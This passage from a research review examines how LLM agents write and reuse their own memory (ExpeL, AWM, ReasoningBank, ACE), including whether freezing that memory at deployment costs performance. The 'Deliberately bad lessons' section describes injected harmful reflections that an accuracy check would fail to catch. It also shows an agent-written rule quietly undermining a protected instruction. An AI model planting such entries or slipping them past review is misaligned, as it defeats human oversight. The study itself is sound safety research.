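Newer models still gain from ExpeL in some tests but show large losses in others, and the results conflict even on ALFWorld alone. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) and *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on that benchmark. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent did far better with no retrieved memory. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill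 Learning* (Xu and Wang, 2026) found a smaller loss when the agent kept learning throughout the test.

| Acting model | Source | Without ExpeL | With ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | *Embodied Task Planning* | 61% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yu and colleagues | 66.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Li and colleagues | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Li and colleagues | 72.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, learning during the test | Xu and Wang | 51.5% | 44.8% |

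Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rules that gave gpt-oss-120b its 24-point gain, so the advice again came from a second model. The same pair of models did much worse on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. ExpeL raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.8% on one set of test tasks and from 5.6% to 12.6% on another. Larger gains were possible, since Yu and colleagues' own method, which rewrites the agent's prompt during practice, reached 58.7% and 46.2%. They suggest that ExpeL suits ALFWorld because the agent can memorise where household objects usually turn up, whereas AppWorld requires the agent to adapt a lesson to a new combination of steps.

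*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ExpeL on a wider range of tasks, including web browsing, tool use and data analysis. ExpeL's average score was 13 points above ReAct's with GPT-4o-mini, 9 points above with Qwen3-32B and 3 points above with DeepSeek-V3.2-exp. But some scores fell sharply, such as DeepSeek's on web browsing, which dropped from 48.1% to 32.8%. Much of the experience was also second-hand, since GPT-4.1 wrote the lessons and many of the trajectories came from GPT-4.1 or from existing datasets.

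Xu and Wang's result is the only one here in which ExpeL kept learning during the test. The agent started with an empty memory, and every task counted towards its score, including the early ones when it had little to draw on. It lost 7 points on ALFWorld but gained 30 on RULER, a test of reading long documents. Xu and Wang did not run a frozen version for comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the continued learning caused the loss on ALFWorld.

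An outdated action format probably explains much of ExpeL's collapse in Li and colleagues' experiment. Their stored trajectories came from an older version of the ALFWorld setup that used a different format for some actions, and agents that copied them issued commands the simulator no longer accepted. When the researchers gave the 14B model complete past trajectories without ExpeL's rules, it succeeded on 20.1% of tasks. Correcting 19 of the 877 lines raised this to 82.1%. They did not repeat the correction for ExpeL.

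That is a hazard of a deployment freeze, because text that was right during practice can become wrong when the software around the agent changes. But people can manage it. The repair was a fixed table of substitutions, which the developers of a frozen agent could apply themselves without letting the agent rewrite anything.

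## Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank: web agents that record how tasks were done

Agents using Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and ReasoningBank usually write instructions for themselves during the test, whereas ExpeL's agent stopped writing them before its test began. After each task on a website, the agent turns what it did into a routine or a lesson that it can use on the next task. AWM raised GPT-4's success rate on a well-known web benchmark by 12 or 20.5 points, depending on the baseline, but the gain has mostly disappeared on newer models.

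### From a finished task to a routine

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) store each routine as a short description of its purpose and a series of steps. A step gives the state of the page, the reason for the next action, and the action itself. When the agent learns during the test, it repeats this cycle:

1. The agent attempts a task with whatever routines it has for that website.
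2. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the verdict is success, a model extracts the parts that could be useful again and replaces the details with placeholders.
4. The scaffold adds the new routines to the agent's context for later tasks on the same site.

Suppose the agent has bought dry cat food on Amazon and had it delivered. That exact task is unlikely to come up again, but searching for a product will, so the model saves a routine for the search and replaces "dry cat food" with "{product-name}".

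The agent can also build larger routines from smaller ones. On a map website, it learned early on to find a place by name. When a later task asked for a place's zip code, the agent used that routine to find the place, worked out the remaining steps, and saved the full sequence as a new routine. A deployment freeze would stop the agent from extending its routines this way.

### How much AWM added on WebArena

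WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and a site for software projects. A program checks whether the agent achieved each task's goal. The benchmark has no practice tasks, so AWM started with no routines and learned from the test tasks as it went. With GPT-4, it solved 35.5% of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues compare this with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best published agent that used no human knowledge of the sites. That is a gain of 12 points. But BrowserGym received each page both as HTML code and as an accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of the page's text, links and buttons. AWM received only the outline. When the researchers gave BrowserGym only the outline, it scored 15.0%, which makes the gain 20.5 points.

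The larger figure is the better estimate of the routines' effect, because both agents saw the same pages. The smaller figure may be closer to what developers would lose under a total ban, since they could still give the agent the HTML. AWM might also have improved with the HTML, but the researchers don't report testing this.

The 15.0% is also hard to reconcile with the baseline's scores on individual sites, which range from 14.8% to 25.5%. Weighted by the number of tasks on each site, those scores give an overall success rate of about 17.5%, even if the agent failed every task that involved more than one site. A later paper with the same lead author, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), lists the GPT baseline at 12.3%. The gain is large whichever figure is right, but its exact size is uncertain.

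Near-duplicate tasks could also have inflated the gain. WebArena's creators produced many of the tasks by filling in templates, so a routine from one task may nearly solve another from the same template. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a test with only one task from each template, 197 in all. AWM scored 33.2%, against 20.5% for the baseline with the same page format. This 12.7-point gain shows that the routines helped with new kinds of task. It is well below the original gain of 20.5 points, as we would expect if repetition accounted for part of that gain, but the agent also had fewer tasks to learn from.

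Most of AWM's improvement on the map tasks came within the first 40. Freezing its routines after a short trial period might therefore keep much of the benefit, but in the WebArena experiments the agent kept updating them throughout.

### Routines from people and from a fixed rule

SteP, an agent that uses 14 routines human experts wrote for WebArena, scored 33.0%, 2.5 points below AWM. On the subset with one task per template, it scored 32.1% to AWM's 33.2%, a difference of about two tasks. SteP differs from AWM in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the routines. Still, it suggests that, on a fixed set of websites, people could replace much of what a total ban would remove. Human guidance looked much weaker in the ExpeL experiment, which used hand-written rules.

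Wang and colleagues also tried making routines without a language model. A simple program grouped past trajectories that had the same sequence of action types, such as click, click, type. It kept one trajectory from each group, then one for each task template, and deleted actions that the website could not execute. The resulting routines were cleaned-up records with no summaries or placeholders.

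On WebArena, these records worked as well as the model's routines. The agent solved 35.6% of tasks with the records and 35.5% with the routines, though it needed slightly more steps with the records (6.3 per task instead of 5.9). On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the agent chose the right action 43.4% of the time with the program's records and 45.1% with the model's routines, compared with 36.2% for the baseline.

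So a ban on guidance written by a model might reduce the gain very little here, provided the scaffold could still show the agent records of its past work, while a ban on anything derived from the agent's experience would remove the whole gain. The program had an advantage it would lack in real use, because it had information on which WebArena tasks came from the same template.

### Frozen and growing routines on Mind2Web

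Mind2Web comes closer to testing a deployment freeze. It consists of recorded tasks on real websites, and the agent predicts the next action at each step. A step counts as a success if the agent picks both the right element on the page and the right action.

In the frozen version, GPT-4 wrote routines from the benchmark's training examples, and they stayed fixed during the test. In the growing version, it wrote them from its own attempts at the test tasks. A third version started with the frozen routines and kept adding more. The baseline was MindAct, an earlier agent without routines.

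| Test tasks | Baseline | Frozen | Growing | Frozen, then growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training tasks | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| On new websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| In new domains, such as travel after shopping | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% | 34.1% |

In new domains, the growing version gained 16.9 points over the baseline and the frozen version gained 14.0, or 83% as much. On similar tasks, freezing helped, probably because the training examples were correct and the agent's own attempts often weren't. Adding new routines to the frozen ones never produced the best score. Wang and colleagues suspect the old routines interfered with the new ones.

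The 83% is less reassuring than it looks. People had annotated the training examples, so the frozen agent was summarising correct demonstrations. An agent that practised by itself would have had worse material. The baseline, MindAct, also used a different prompt format, which may explain much of the gap. On GPT-3.5, MindAct scored 17.4% on the similar tasks, while Synapse, an agent that uses AWM's format but shows the model whole recorded examples, scored 30.6%. Replacing those examples with AWM's routines raised the score to 34.6%, so most of the improvement over MindAct didn't depend on the routines.

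The new-domain test supports the same conclusion. The researchers picked the frozen agent's routines at random from all the training domains, so few of them could have been relevant, yet the agent scored 14 points above the baseline. The 2.9-point gap between the agents with frozen and growing routines is a more useful comparison, because those two agents shared a format.

In new domains, however, the frozen agent got every step right on 0.7% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the baseline and 1.7% for the growing agent. All three rates are very low, but there is no evidence in them that frozen routines helped the agent complete whole tasks.

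### ReasoningBank: lessons from failures too

AWM discards attempts that it judges to have failed, but *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses them as well. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons explaining either why it worked or how to avoid the mistake. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The lessons are more general than AWM's routines, and the prompt forbids mentioning specific websites or queries.

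For a new task, ReasoningBank's scaffold finds the most similar past task and copies its lessons into the system prompt. It never deletes anything from its store. Locking the system prompt would disable both ReasoningBank and the version of Reflexion that kept its notes there.

In one test, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. The agent without memory looked at the table of recent orders and gave the latest date. With a lesson from ReasoningBank about checking the full history, the agent found the earliest order.

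Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. They also ran AWM.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank gained 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points. AWM gained 3.6 and 0.9 points on the Gemini models and lost 0.9 on Claude.

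Learning from failures accounted for less than half of ReasoningBank's gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. AWM's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failed attempts to its material. This makes sense because a routine recorded from a failed attempt gives the agent steps that led to failure, while a written lesson can explain what to avoid.

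The agent's score fell from 49.7% with the lessons from one past task to 46.0% with those from two and 44.4% with those from four. The researchers ran this comparison on test tasks and then used one past task as their default, which may slightly inflate the shopping result.

Extra attempts don't explain the gain either. The agent without memory scored 42.2% when it made five attempts at each shopping task and a model picked the best, compared with 49.7% in one attempt with ReasoningBank.

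ReasoningBank also helped agents fix software bugs. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs, and a bug counts as fixed if the agent's changes pass the project's tests. With ReasoningBank, the share of bugs fixed rose from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with slightly fewer steps per bug. The researchers left AWM out of this test because agents on these tasks can run any command, which makes it hard to extract fixed routines.

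### Why AWM's gain shrank

AWM's gain may have fallen from 20.5 points to almost nothing partly because of how Ouyang and colleagues rebuilt it. The original agent had all its routines for a website in context. The rebuilt agent saw only the routines from the most similar past task, because Ouyang and colleagues gave it the same retrieval system as ReasoningBank to compare the methods on equal terms.

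But AWM's gain had already shrunk when its lead author tested it on a newer model. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all 812 WebArena tasks, and the score rose from 32.7% to 36.3%. Claude scored nearly as high without the routines as GPT-4 had with them.

The change is even clearer on Mind2Web. In new domains, AWM raised GPT-4's score from 18.6% to 35.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0% without memory and 34.4% with AWM. The likely reason is that newer models can already search a shop or open a user's order history, so a routine that describes the steps helps them little.

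That would explain a gain of zero better than a loss. The agents also still had room to improve, since people solve about 78% of WebArena tasks, far more than any of these agents. The remaining failures may require details that the routines leave out. For example, one AWM routine for adding up a customer's orders amounted to opening the account page, opening the full order history and sending a summary. It left out whether to look through several pages of orders, when to stop and how to calculate the total. A good model can find the order history by itself, but it may still need to be told to check the later pages.

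### Reruns in 2026

Two groups have since tested both methods with repeated runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran each experiment three times and told the agent whether it had succeeded, instead of relying on a model's judgement. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested whether an agent would do better to spend its computation on more actions instead of on memory. They allowed the agent without memory 15 steps per task and the agents with memory 10. The agent without memory often still used less text in total, because the others had to write their routines and reread them at every step.

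*MemGuard* (2026), which also tested ReasoningBank, found much larger gains. These are the WebArena results from all three papers:

| Source and model | Plain agent | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| Ye and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | not tested | 51.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | not tested | 40.5% |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
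| Hajimiri and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 27.0% | 24.6% |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| *MemGuard*, lower baseline | 32.8% | not shown | 38.6% |
| *MemGuard*, higher baseline | 44.2% | not shown | 50.5% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on GPT-5-mini could easily be chance. With three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points and still not statistically significant. The effect also varied by site. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7 points on the shopping tasks and lost nearly 5 on the map tasks. Ye and colleagues ran the tasks in the usual order, which tends to start with easier ones. When they shuffled the tasks, both methods scored below the plain agent.

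On the GitLab tasks, three identical runs of the plain GPT-5-mini agent differed by up to 4.4 points, and three runs with ReasoningBank differed by up to 7.8. A chance event early in a run can change what the agent writes, which affects every later task. Most earlier experiments ran each method only once, so a reported gain of 4 or 5 points on a single site is weak evidence of improvement.

The extra steps explain only part of the plain agent's lead in the experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues, who also ran Gemini 3 Flash without memory and with a limit of 10 steps. Its average over the four sites works out to 41.4%, about 2 points higher than either memory method with the same limit. The comparison is more direct for AWM, which ran on the same code as the plain agent. ReasoningBank used its own code, prompts and settings, and its original experiments allowed 30 steps. Hajimiri and colleagues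 also tested Qwen on three sites, with 15 steps for the memory methods and 20 for the plain agent. AWM and ReasoningBank still trailed the plain agent on all three.

AWM beat the 10-step plain agent on the forum site, 47.5% to 45.3%, but the plain agent caught up when it had 15 steps. On a benchmark of office software tasks, ReasoningBank and the plain 15-step agent tied at 55.6%, and AWM scored 53.5%.

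It is still unclear whether ReasoningBank's gains hold up, because *MemGuard* found gains of about 6 points, close to the original results, with higher success on every site. Neither model strength nor the benchmark explains the disagreement, since the baselines in *MemGuard* fall within the range of those in the other two papers. Differences in scaffolds probably matter, but no experiment has isolated their effect. The two 2026 reruns agree on AWM, and neither found an overall gain on WebArena.

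Results on other tasks vary too. In *Memory Tax* (2026), ReasoningBank raised the success rate on the ALFWorld household tasks from 52.2% to 62.7%, but a simpler method of retrieving stored text reached 73.1%. On the WebShop shopping tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the score from 45.9 to 34.3 while using about four times as much text per task.

A modest gain looks most plausible in software. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) splits a bug fix into stages and retrieves experience only for the current stage. This raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified by an average of 4.7 points across four models, with gains of 5.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3 for the stronger Claude 4.0 Sonnet. Retrieving experience for the whole task gave unstable results.

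*VibeMemBench* (2026) gave five coding agents a fixed set of past experience, and their scores on 111 tasks rose by 0 to 4.5 points. These gains are similar to ReasoningBank's, which came from a growing set of lessons, but with so few tasks, each of the five results is compatible with no effect.

Giving an agent more freedom to edit its own instructions didn't produce a gain either. Ye and colleagues used a benchmark of office work to test an agent that could rewrite its system prompt and create skill files after each task. Its success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with gpt-oss-120b and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. These results don't suggest that a protected core would have hurt the agent's performance.

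### Lessons that passed the check

AWM and ReasoningBank already have a weak approval rule, since a model judges each attempt before the scaffold saves anything from it, but the judge is often wrong. Hajimiri and colleagues found that on the shopping site, about half of AWM's routines came from attempts that had actually failed. More than half of the attempts that ReasoningBank used for its lessons about success had also failed. On the forum site, where AWM did best, only 11% to 19% of its routines came from failures.

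They argue that a better model wouldn't necessarily fix this. The judge gets the agent's account of what it did and sometimes the final page, but not the pages in between, so it can't check whether the agent found a number or made it up.

Yet these errors cannot be the main reason the gains shrank. Ouyang and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy at 72.7% on the shopping tasks, then simulated better and worse judges. ReasoningBank scored about the same when the judge was anywhere from 70% to 90% accurate, and only slightly better when it was always right. Ye and colleagues supplied the true outcome of every task and still found no reliable gain.

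Even a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful lesson. In one WebArena task, a user asked to see something that could help with jaw clenching. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it gave medical advice instead. After being told that it had failed, it wrote a lesson about asking for a patient's history before giving medical guidance. In another case, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 one day. The checking program marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0", and the agent concluded that it should look for purchases made under other accounts.

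An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a success. One task asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour. The map site's route planner failed to load, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance and guessed the driving time. It correctly answered yes, then saved the method as a reliable fallback. In runs where this method entered memory early, the agent used it more and more often in place of the route planner. An approval rule that checks only whether the task succeeded would accept this lesson. A human reviewer would probably notice the problem, but would have more than 500 lessons to read from a single ReasoningBank run through the 187 shopping tasks.

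## Agentic Context Engineering: one playbook frozen, another still growing

An agent using ReasoningBank sees the lessons from one past task at a time. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) instead collects everything the agent learns in a single list, the playbook, which the scaffold loads in full with each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested playbooks frozen after practice and playbooks that the agent kept editing during the test. By the paper's averages, a frozen playbook keeps 87% of the gain, but on the harder tasks it keeps only about half.

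### How the playbook grows

ACE splits the work among three roles, and DeepSeek-V3.1 plays all of them in the main experiments. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt. The reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, diagnoses mistakes, and gives each entry the generator used a helpful, harmful or neutral tag. The curator compares the diagnosis with the playbook and writes new entries only for what is missing. An ordinary program then adds them to the playbook and updates the tag counts, so the language model never rewrites the older entries.

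Each playbook entry has an identifier, counts of helpful and harmful tags, and a piece of advice. One sample entry on the project's code page, ace-agent's *Agentic Context Engineering*, is a reminder about time zone conversions and has six helpful tags and no harmful ones.

The prompts for the reflector and curator include a worked example from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. In it, a user wants to know how much money they have sent to their roommates. The agent guesses who the roommates are from words like "rent" in the payment descriptions and arrives at 79 instead of 1,068. The reflector identifies that the agent used the wrong source of information, and the curator adds a rule to look up relationships in the phone's contacts. The researchers wrote this example to show the model what a good lesson looks like, so some of the advice in an ACE playbook may have come from people.

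Zhang and colleagues also describe a step that merges near-duplicate entries and prunes the playbook when it gets too long. In practice, playbooks mostly grow. The merging step is off by default in the released code. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) used ACE as a baseline and had to cap the playbook at 100 entries because, it reports, the code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively.

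### Why ACE adds instead of rewriting

ACE builds on Dynamic Cheatsheet, which Suzgun and colleagues introduced earlier in 2025. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites its entire memory, the cheatsheet, after each task. The model evaluates its own work, so the method needs no answer key. Suzgun and colleagues tested it mainly on self-contained problems, such as competition mathematics, where a short trick or piece of code can be enough to help with the next problem.

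On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues saw a failure they call context collapse. After 60 steps, the cheatsheet was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the cheatsheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no cheatsheet.

One collapse doesn't show how often collapses happen, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the agent's overall AppWorld average from 42.4% to 51.9%. Better evidence against rewriting comes from an ablation on the normal AppWorld tasks, where ACE gained 17.0 points when it made small additions and only 3.6 when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time. So some limits on self-editing can improve performance. The agent did much better here when it could add entries but not rewrite old ones, which is less freedom than Dynamic Cheatsheet gives it.

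### What a freeze costs on AppWorld

The agent practised on 90 tasks, going through them up to five times. Zhang and colleagues ran this practice in two ways. In one, the reflector had access to a correct program for each task. In the other, it had only signals from running code, such as error messages. They then tested the agent on AppWorld's normal tasks and on a harder set.

The overall average combines four scores. Two are the shares of normal and harder tasks that the agent completed. The other two count the groups of related tasks in which the agent completed every task.

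| Agent | Normal tasks | Harder tasks | Average of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Frozen playbook, correct answers in practice | 76.2% | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| Frozen playbook, no correct answers | 75.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
| Growing playbook, no practice | 67.9% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| Growing playbook, after practice | 69.6% | 66.0% | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues do not calculate how much freezing the playbook reduces the gain, but their averages allow an estimate. Without correct answers, the frozen playbook raised the average from 42.4 to 57.2, a gain of 14.8 points, while the playbook that kept growing after practice raised it to 59.5, a gain of 17.1 points. The frozen playbook therefore achieved 87% of the growing playbook's gain.

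That average combines two opposite results. Further editing lowered the completion rate on the normal tasks from 75.0% to 69.6%, so freezing the playbook would have helped there. On the harder tasks, further editing raised the rate from 54.4% to 66.0%. The frozen playbook achieved only 12.9 of the 24.5 points gained with continued editing, or 53%.

The average also gives both sets equal weight, although AppWorld has 417 harder tasks and 168 normal ones. Across all 585 tasks, the agent completed 73 more with the frozen playbook than with none, and 112 more with the growing one. The frozen playbook therefore produced 65% of the growing one's gain.

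The results probably split because the harder tasks involve apps that do not appear in practice. A playbook written beforehand can't contain advice about an app the agent has never used, while an agent that keeps writing can learn the app's quirks from the first few tasks. The shop agent would face the same problem if its website were redesigned. On the normal tasks, practice had already covered the apps, and new entries may have distracted the agent more than they informed it.

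Banning the playbook entirely would lower scores much more than freezing it, even if developers could still show the agent worked examples. Filling the prompt with examples from the practice tasks raised the average to only 46.0%. GEPA, a method that optimises a prompt during practice, reached 46.4%. In the AWM experiments, cleaned-up records of past attempts worked about as well as the model's own routines, but on AppWorld the playbook worked far better than examples.

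### How far to trust the 87%

The agent with the growing playbook could learn from the test tasks, an advantage that has nothing to do with better editing. It answered each task before updating the playbook, so it never saw a task's feedback in advance. But AppWorld's tasks come in groups of close variants, and an agent that has worked on one variant may find the next one easier. An agent in real use would benefit in the same way if its users kept asking for similar things, but otherwise the advantage of continued editing would probably be smaller.

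The two playbooks also may not have started out the same. The paper marks the growing runs as using no correct answers, but it does not say whether the earlier practice used any. If it did, the fair comparison is with the frozen playbook that scored 59.4%. Further editing would then have added only 0.1 points to the average, so the frozen playbook would have kept nearly all of the gain.

Chance could also explain the 2.3-point difference between the frozen and growing playbooks without correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report two frozen playbooks made with a limit of five rounds of reflection, and their averages on the normal set were 67.6% and 70.3%. That 2.7-point gap is larger, though other settings may have differed between those runs. The 11.6-point difference on the harder tasks is much less likely to be due to chance.

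Freezing the playbook lost a larger share of the gain on two other models. The average for gpt-oss-120b was 34.6% without a playbook, 39.4% with a frozen one and 42.2% with a growing one, so the frozen playbook kept 63% of the growing one's gain. For GPT-5.1, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on the normal tasks, the averages were 54.2%, 61.3% and 65.8%, so the frozen playbook kept 61%. It is also unclear in these comparisons how much the growing agents had practised. GPT-5.1 did better on the normal tasks when it kept editing its playbook, so continued editing does not always hurt on those tasks, as it did for DeepSeek.

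### When nobody corrects the agent

On AppWorld, broken code produces an error message even if nobody supplies the right answer, but some mistakes produce no error. In another example from the reflector's prompt, the agent's code stops after a fixed number of pages and counts 10 playlists instead of 23. Only the test results reveal the mistake.

Financial tasks offer even less of this natural feedback. FiNER requires the model to label figures in company reports with one of 139 types, and a wrong label does not cause a crash. Formula requires calculations from financial data. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on both, with and without giving the reflector the correct answers.

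| Method | FiNER | Formula | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% | 67.5% | 69.1% |
| ACE, frozen, correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| ACE, frozen, no correct answers | 71.1% | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| ACE, growing, correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| ACE, growing, no correct answers | 67.3% | 78.5% | 72.9% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, growing, correct answers | 74.2% | 69.5% | 71.8% |
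| Dynamic Cheatsheet, growing, no correct answers | 68.3% | 62.5% | 65.4% |

When the agent had no access to correct answers, the growing ACE playbook lowered the FiNER score by 3.4 points, and Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the average over both tasks by 3.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to misleading entries, which an agent cannot recognise when it gets no feedback that an answer was wrong.

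The evidence for harm is stronger for Dynamic Cheatsheet than for ACE. Without access to correct answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the FiNER score on all four models tested, by between 2.4 and 10.8 points. ACE lowered it only on DeepSeek and raised it by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the other three. FiNER scores also vary for no obvious reason. As the similarity threshold for merging entries in ACE rose, the frozen playbook's score went from 77.0% to 73.9% and then to 78.6%.

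With DeepSeek, frozen playbooks beat growing ones on the finance average by 5.3 points when correct answers were available and by 4.2 when they weren't. This contradicts the paper's claim that the growing version reliably does best across all models. But the frozen playbooks were built over several passes through a separate set of practice questions, and the paper doesn't report whether the growing ones had any practice. If they had none, their nearly empty playbooks would have put them at a disadvantage on the early test questions. The result is good evidence for practice, but weaker evidence about whether an agent should stop updating its playbook afterwards.

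### Deliberately bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much harmful lessons reduce the benefit of a playbook. At regular intervals during practice on FiNER, they replaced the normal reflector with one instructed to give harmful lessons. With a harmful reflection at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, 4 points below the score with no playbook. With one every five steps, accuracy was 76.1%, and with one every hundred it was 78.2%, almost the same as with no harmful reflections.

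That is reassuring about accuracy only if the bad lessons are occasional and the rest are sound. The clean run scored 78.3%, the same as the run with correct answers, so the other reflections were probably well informed. An agent without feedback may keep drawing the same wrong lesson, as the web agent did when it adopted straight-line distance instead of a route planner.

This result is less reassuring about safety. Accuracy barely changed when one reflection in a hundred was harmful, so an accuracy test would be unlikely to catch a dangerous entry that rarely affects the score. A rule that approved any playbook that scored better than having none would have accepted even the one in which one reflection in five was harmful.

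The choice of reflector mattered little. DeepSeek scored 76.6% with reflections written by gpt-oss-120b, 78.5% with GPT-5.1's, and 78.3% with its own. On this task, having a different model diagnose the mistakes would preserve nearly all of the gain. But in the ExpeL experiment, the advantage over the researchers' rules disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote its own.

### Longer playbooks in later tests

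*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE on five specialist tasks. It used DeepSeek-V3.1 for four of them and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for the fifth, which was to identify unsafe requests. The researchers supplied correct answers where they could.

| Task | No playbook | ACE, frozen | ACE, growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling financial figures (FiNER) | 58.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
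| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| Diagnosing a disease from symptoms | 63.7% | 79.2% | 62.3% |
| Predicting criminal charges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Identifying unsafe requests (score from 0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The frozen playbook did better on all five. As in the finance experiments, this is mostly due to practice, because the growing playbook started empty and the frozen one could draw on up to five passes through the training questions.

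On FiNER, practice beyond the first pass did not improve accuracy. After that pass, the playbook had 12,000 tokens and accuracy was 71%. By the end, it had grown to 79,000 tokens and accuracy was 70%. Stopping after one pass would have left a much shorter text to review. At 79,000 tokens, a playbook is roughly as long as a novel, so a rule that a person must approve its contents would take a lot of work to follow.

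Ye and colleagues' own system gives the agent more freedom during practice. One agent writes the guidance as files and code, and a second agent revises the first one's method for writing it. The guidance is fixed before the test, and it beat ACE's frozen playbook on every task, including FiNER, where it scored 75%. Freezing the guidance at deployment therefore doesn't have to limit how ambitious the self-editing is beforehand.

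### Good and bad playbooks from the same procedure

ACE's gains on agent tasks have varied widely when other researchers tested it. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ACE as a baseline with GPT-4.1 mini, and it raised success on the ALFWorld household tasks from 75.4% to 93.3%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) reported a rise from 64.6% to only 66.9%. The same paper also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which reached 70.7% on ALFWorld but lowered the score on the WebShop shopping tasks from 0.429 to 0.136.

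In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of this variation. They had ACE write three playbooks for each of 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, then froze them before the test. Within a combination, the runs differed only in the order of the practice tasks and the randomness of the model's output. On AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B completed 78.4% of tasks without a playbook. With its three playbooks, it completed 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%.

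Playbooks lowered the average score across all 11 combinations from 54.4% to 51.2%, but excluding one combination, they raised it by about 2 points. In that combination, Qwen3.8-27B was told only whether it had passed or failed each AppWorld practice task, and its playbooks reduced its score from 78.4% to an average of 19.2%. On ALFWorld, playbooks produced large gains for both models tested.

So freezing the first playbook an agent writes is risky, because it can lock in a bad playbook as easily as a good one. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the comparison that produced their 87%. Dynamic Cheatsheet did better than ACE in this experiment. Its frozen cheatsheets raised the average over eight combinations from 53.8% to 61.3%. They also helped on WebShop with all three models, so the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues saw there is not inevitable.

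ACE's helpful and harmful counts were a poor guide to which entries were bad. In the AppWorld combination with the large loss, one rule required the agent to give a non-empty answer whenever it finished a task, although many AppWorld tasks require no answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent answered on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. When the reflector could see the result of each unit test, it wrote no such rule.

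The agent's rule also shows a limit of a protected core. Zhang and colleagues' fixed prompt for AppWorld tells the agent to give no answer when a task does not ask for one. If Pham and colleagues kept that instruction, the agent's rule undermined it while leaving its text unchanged.

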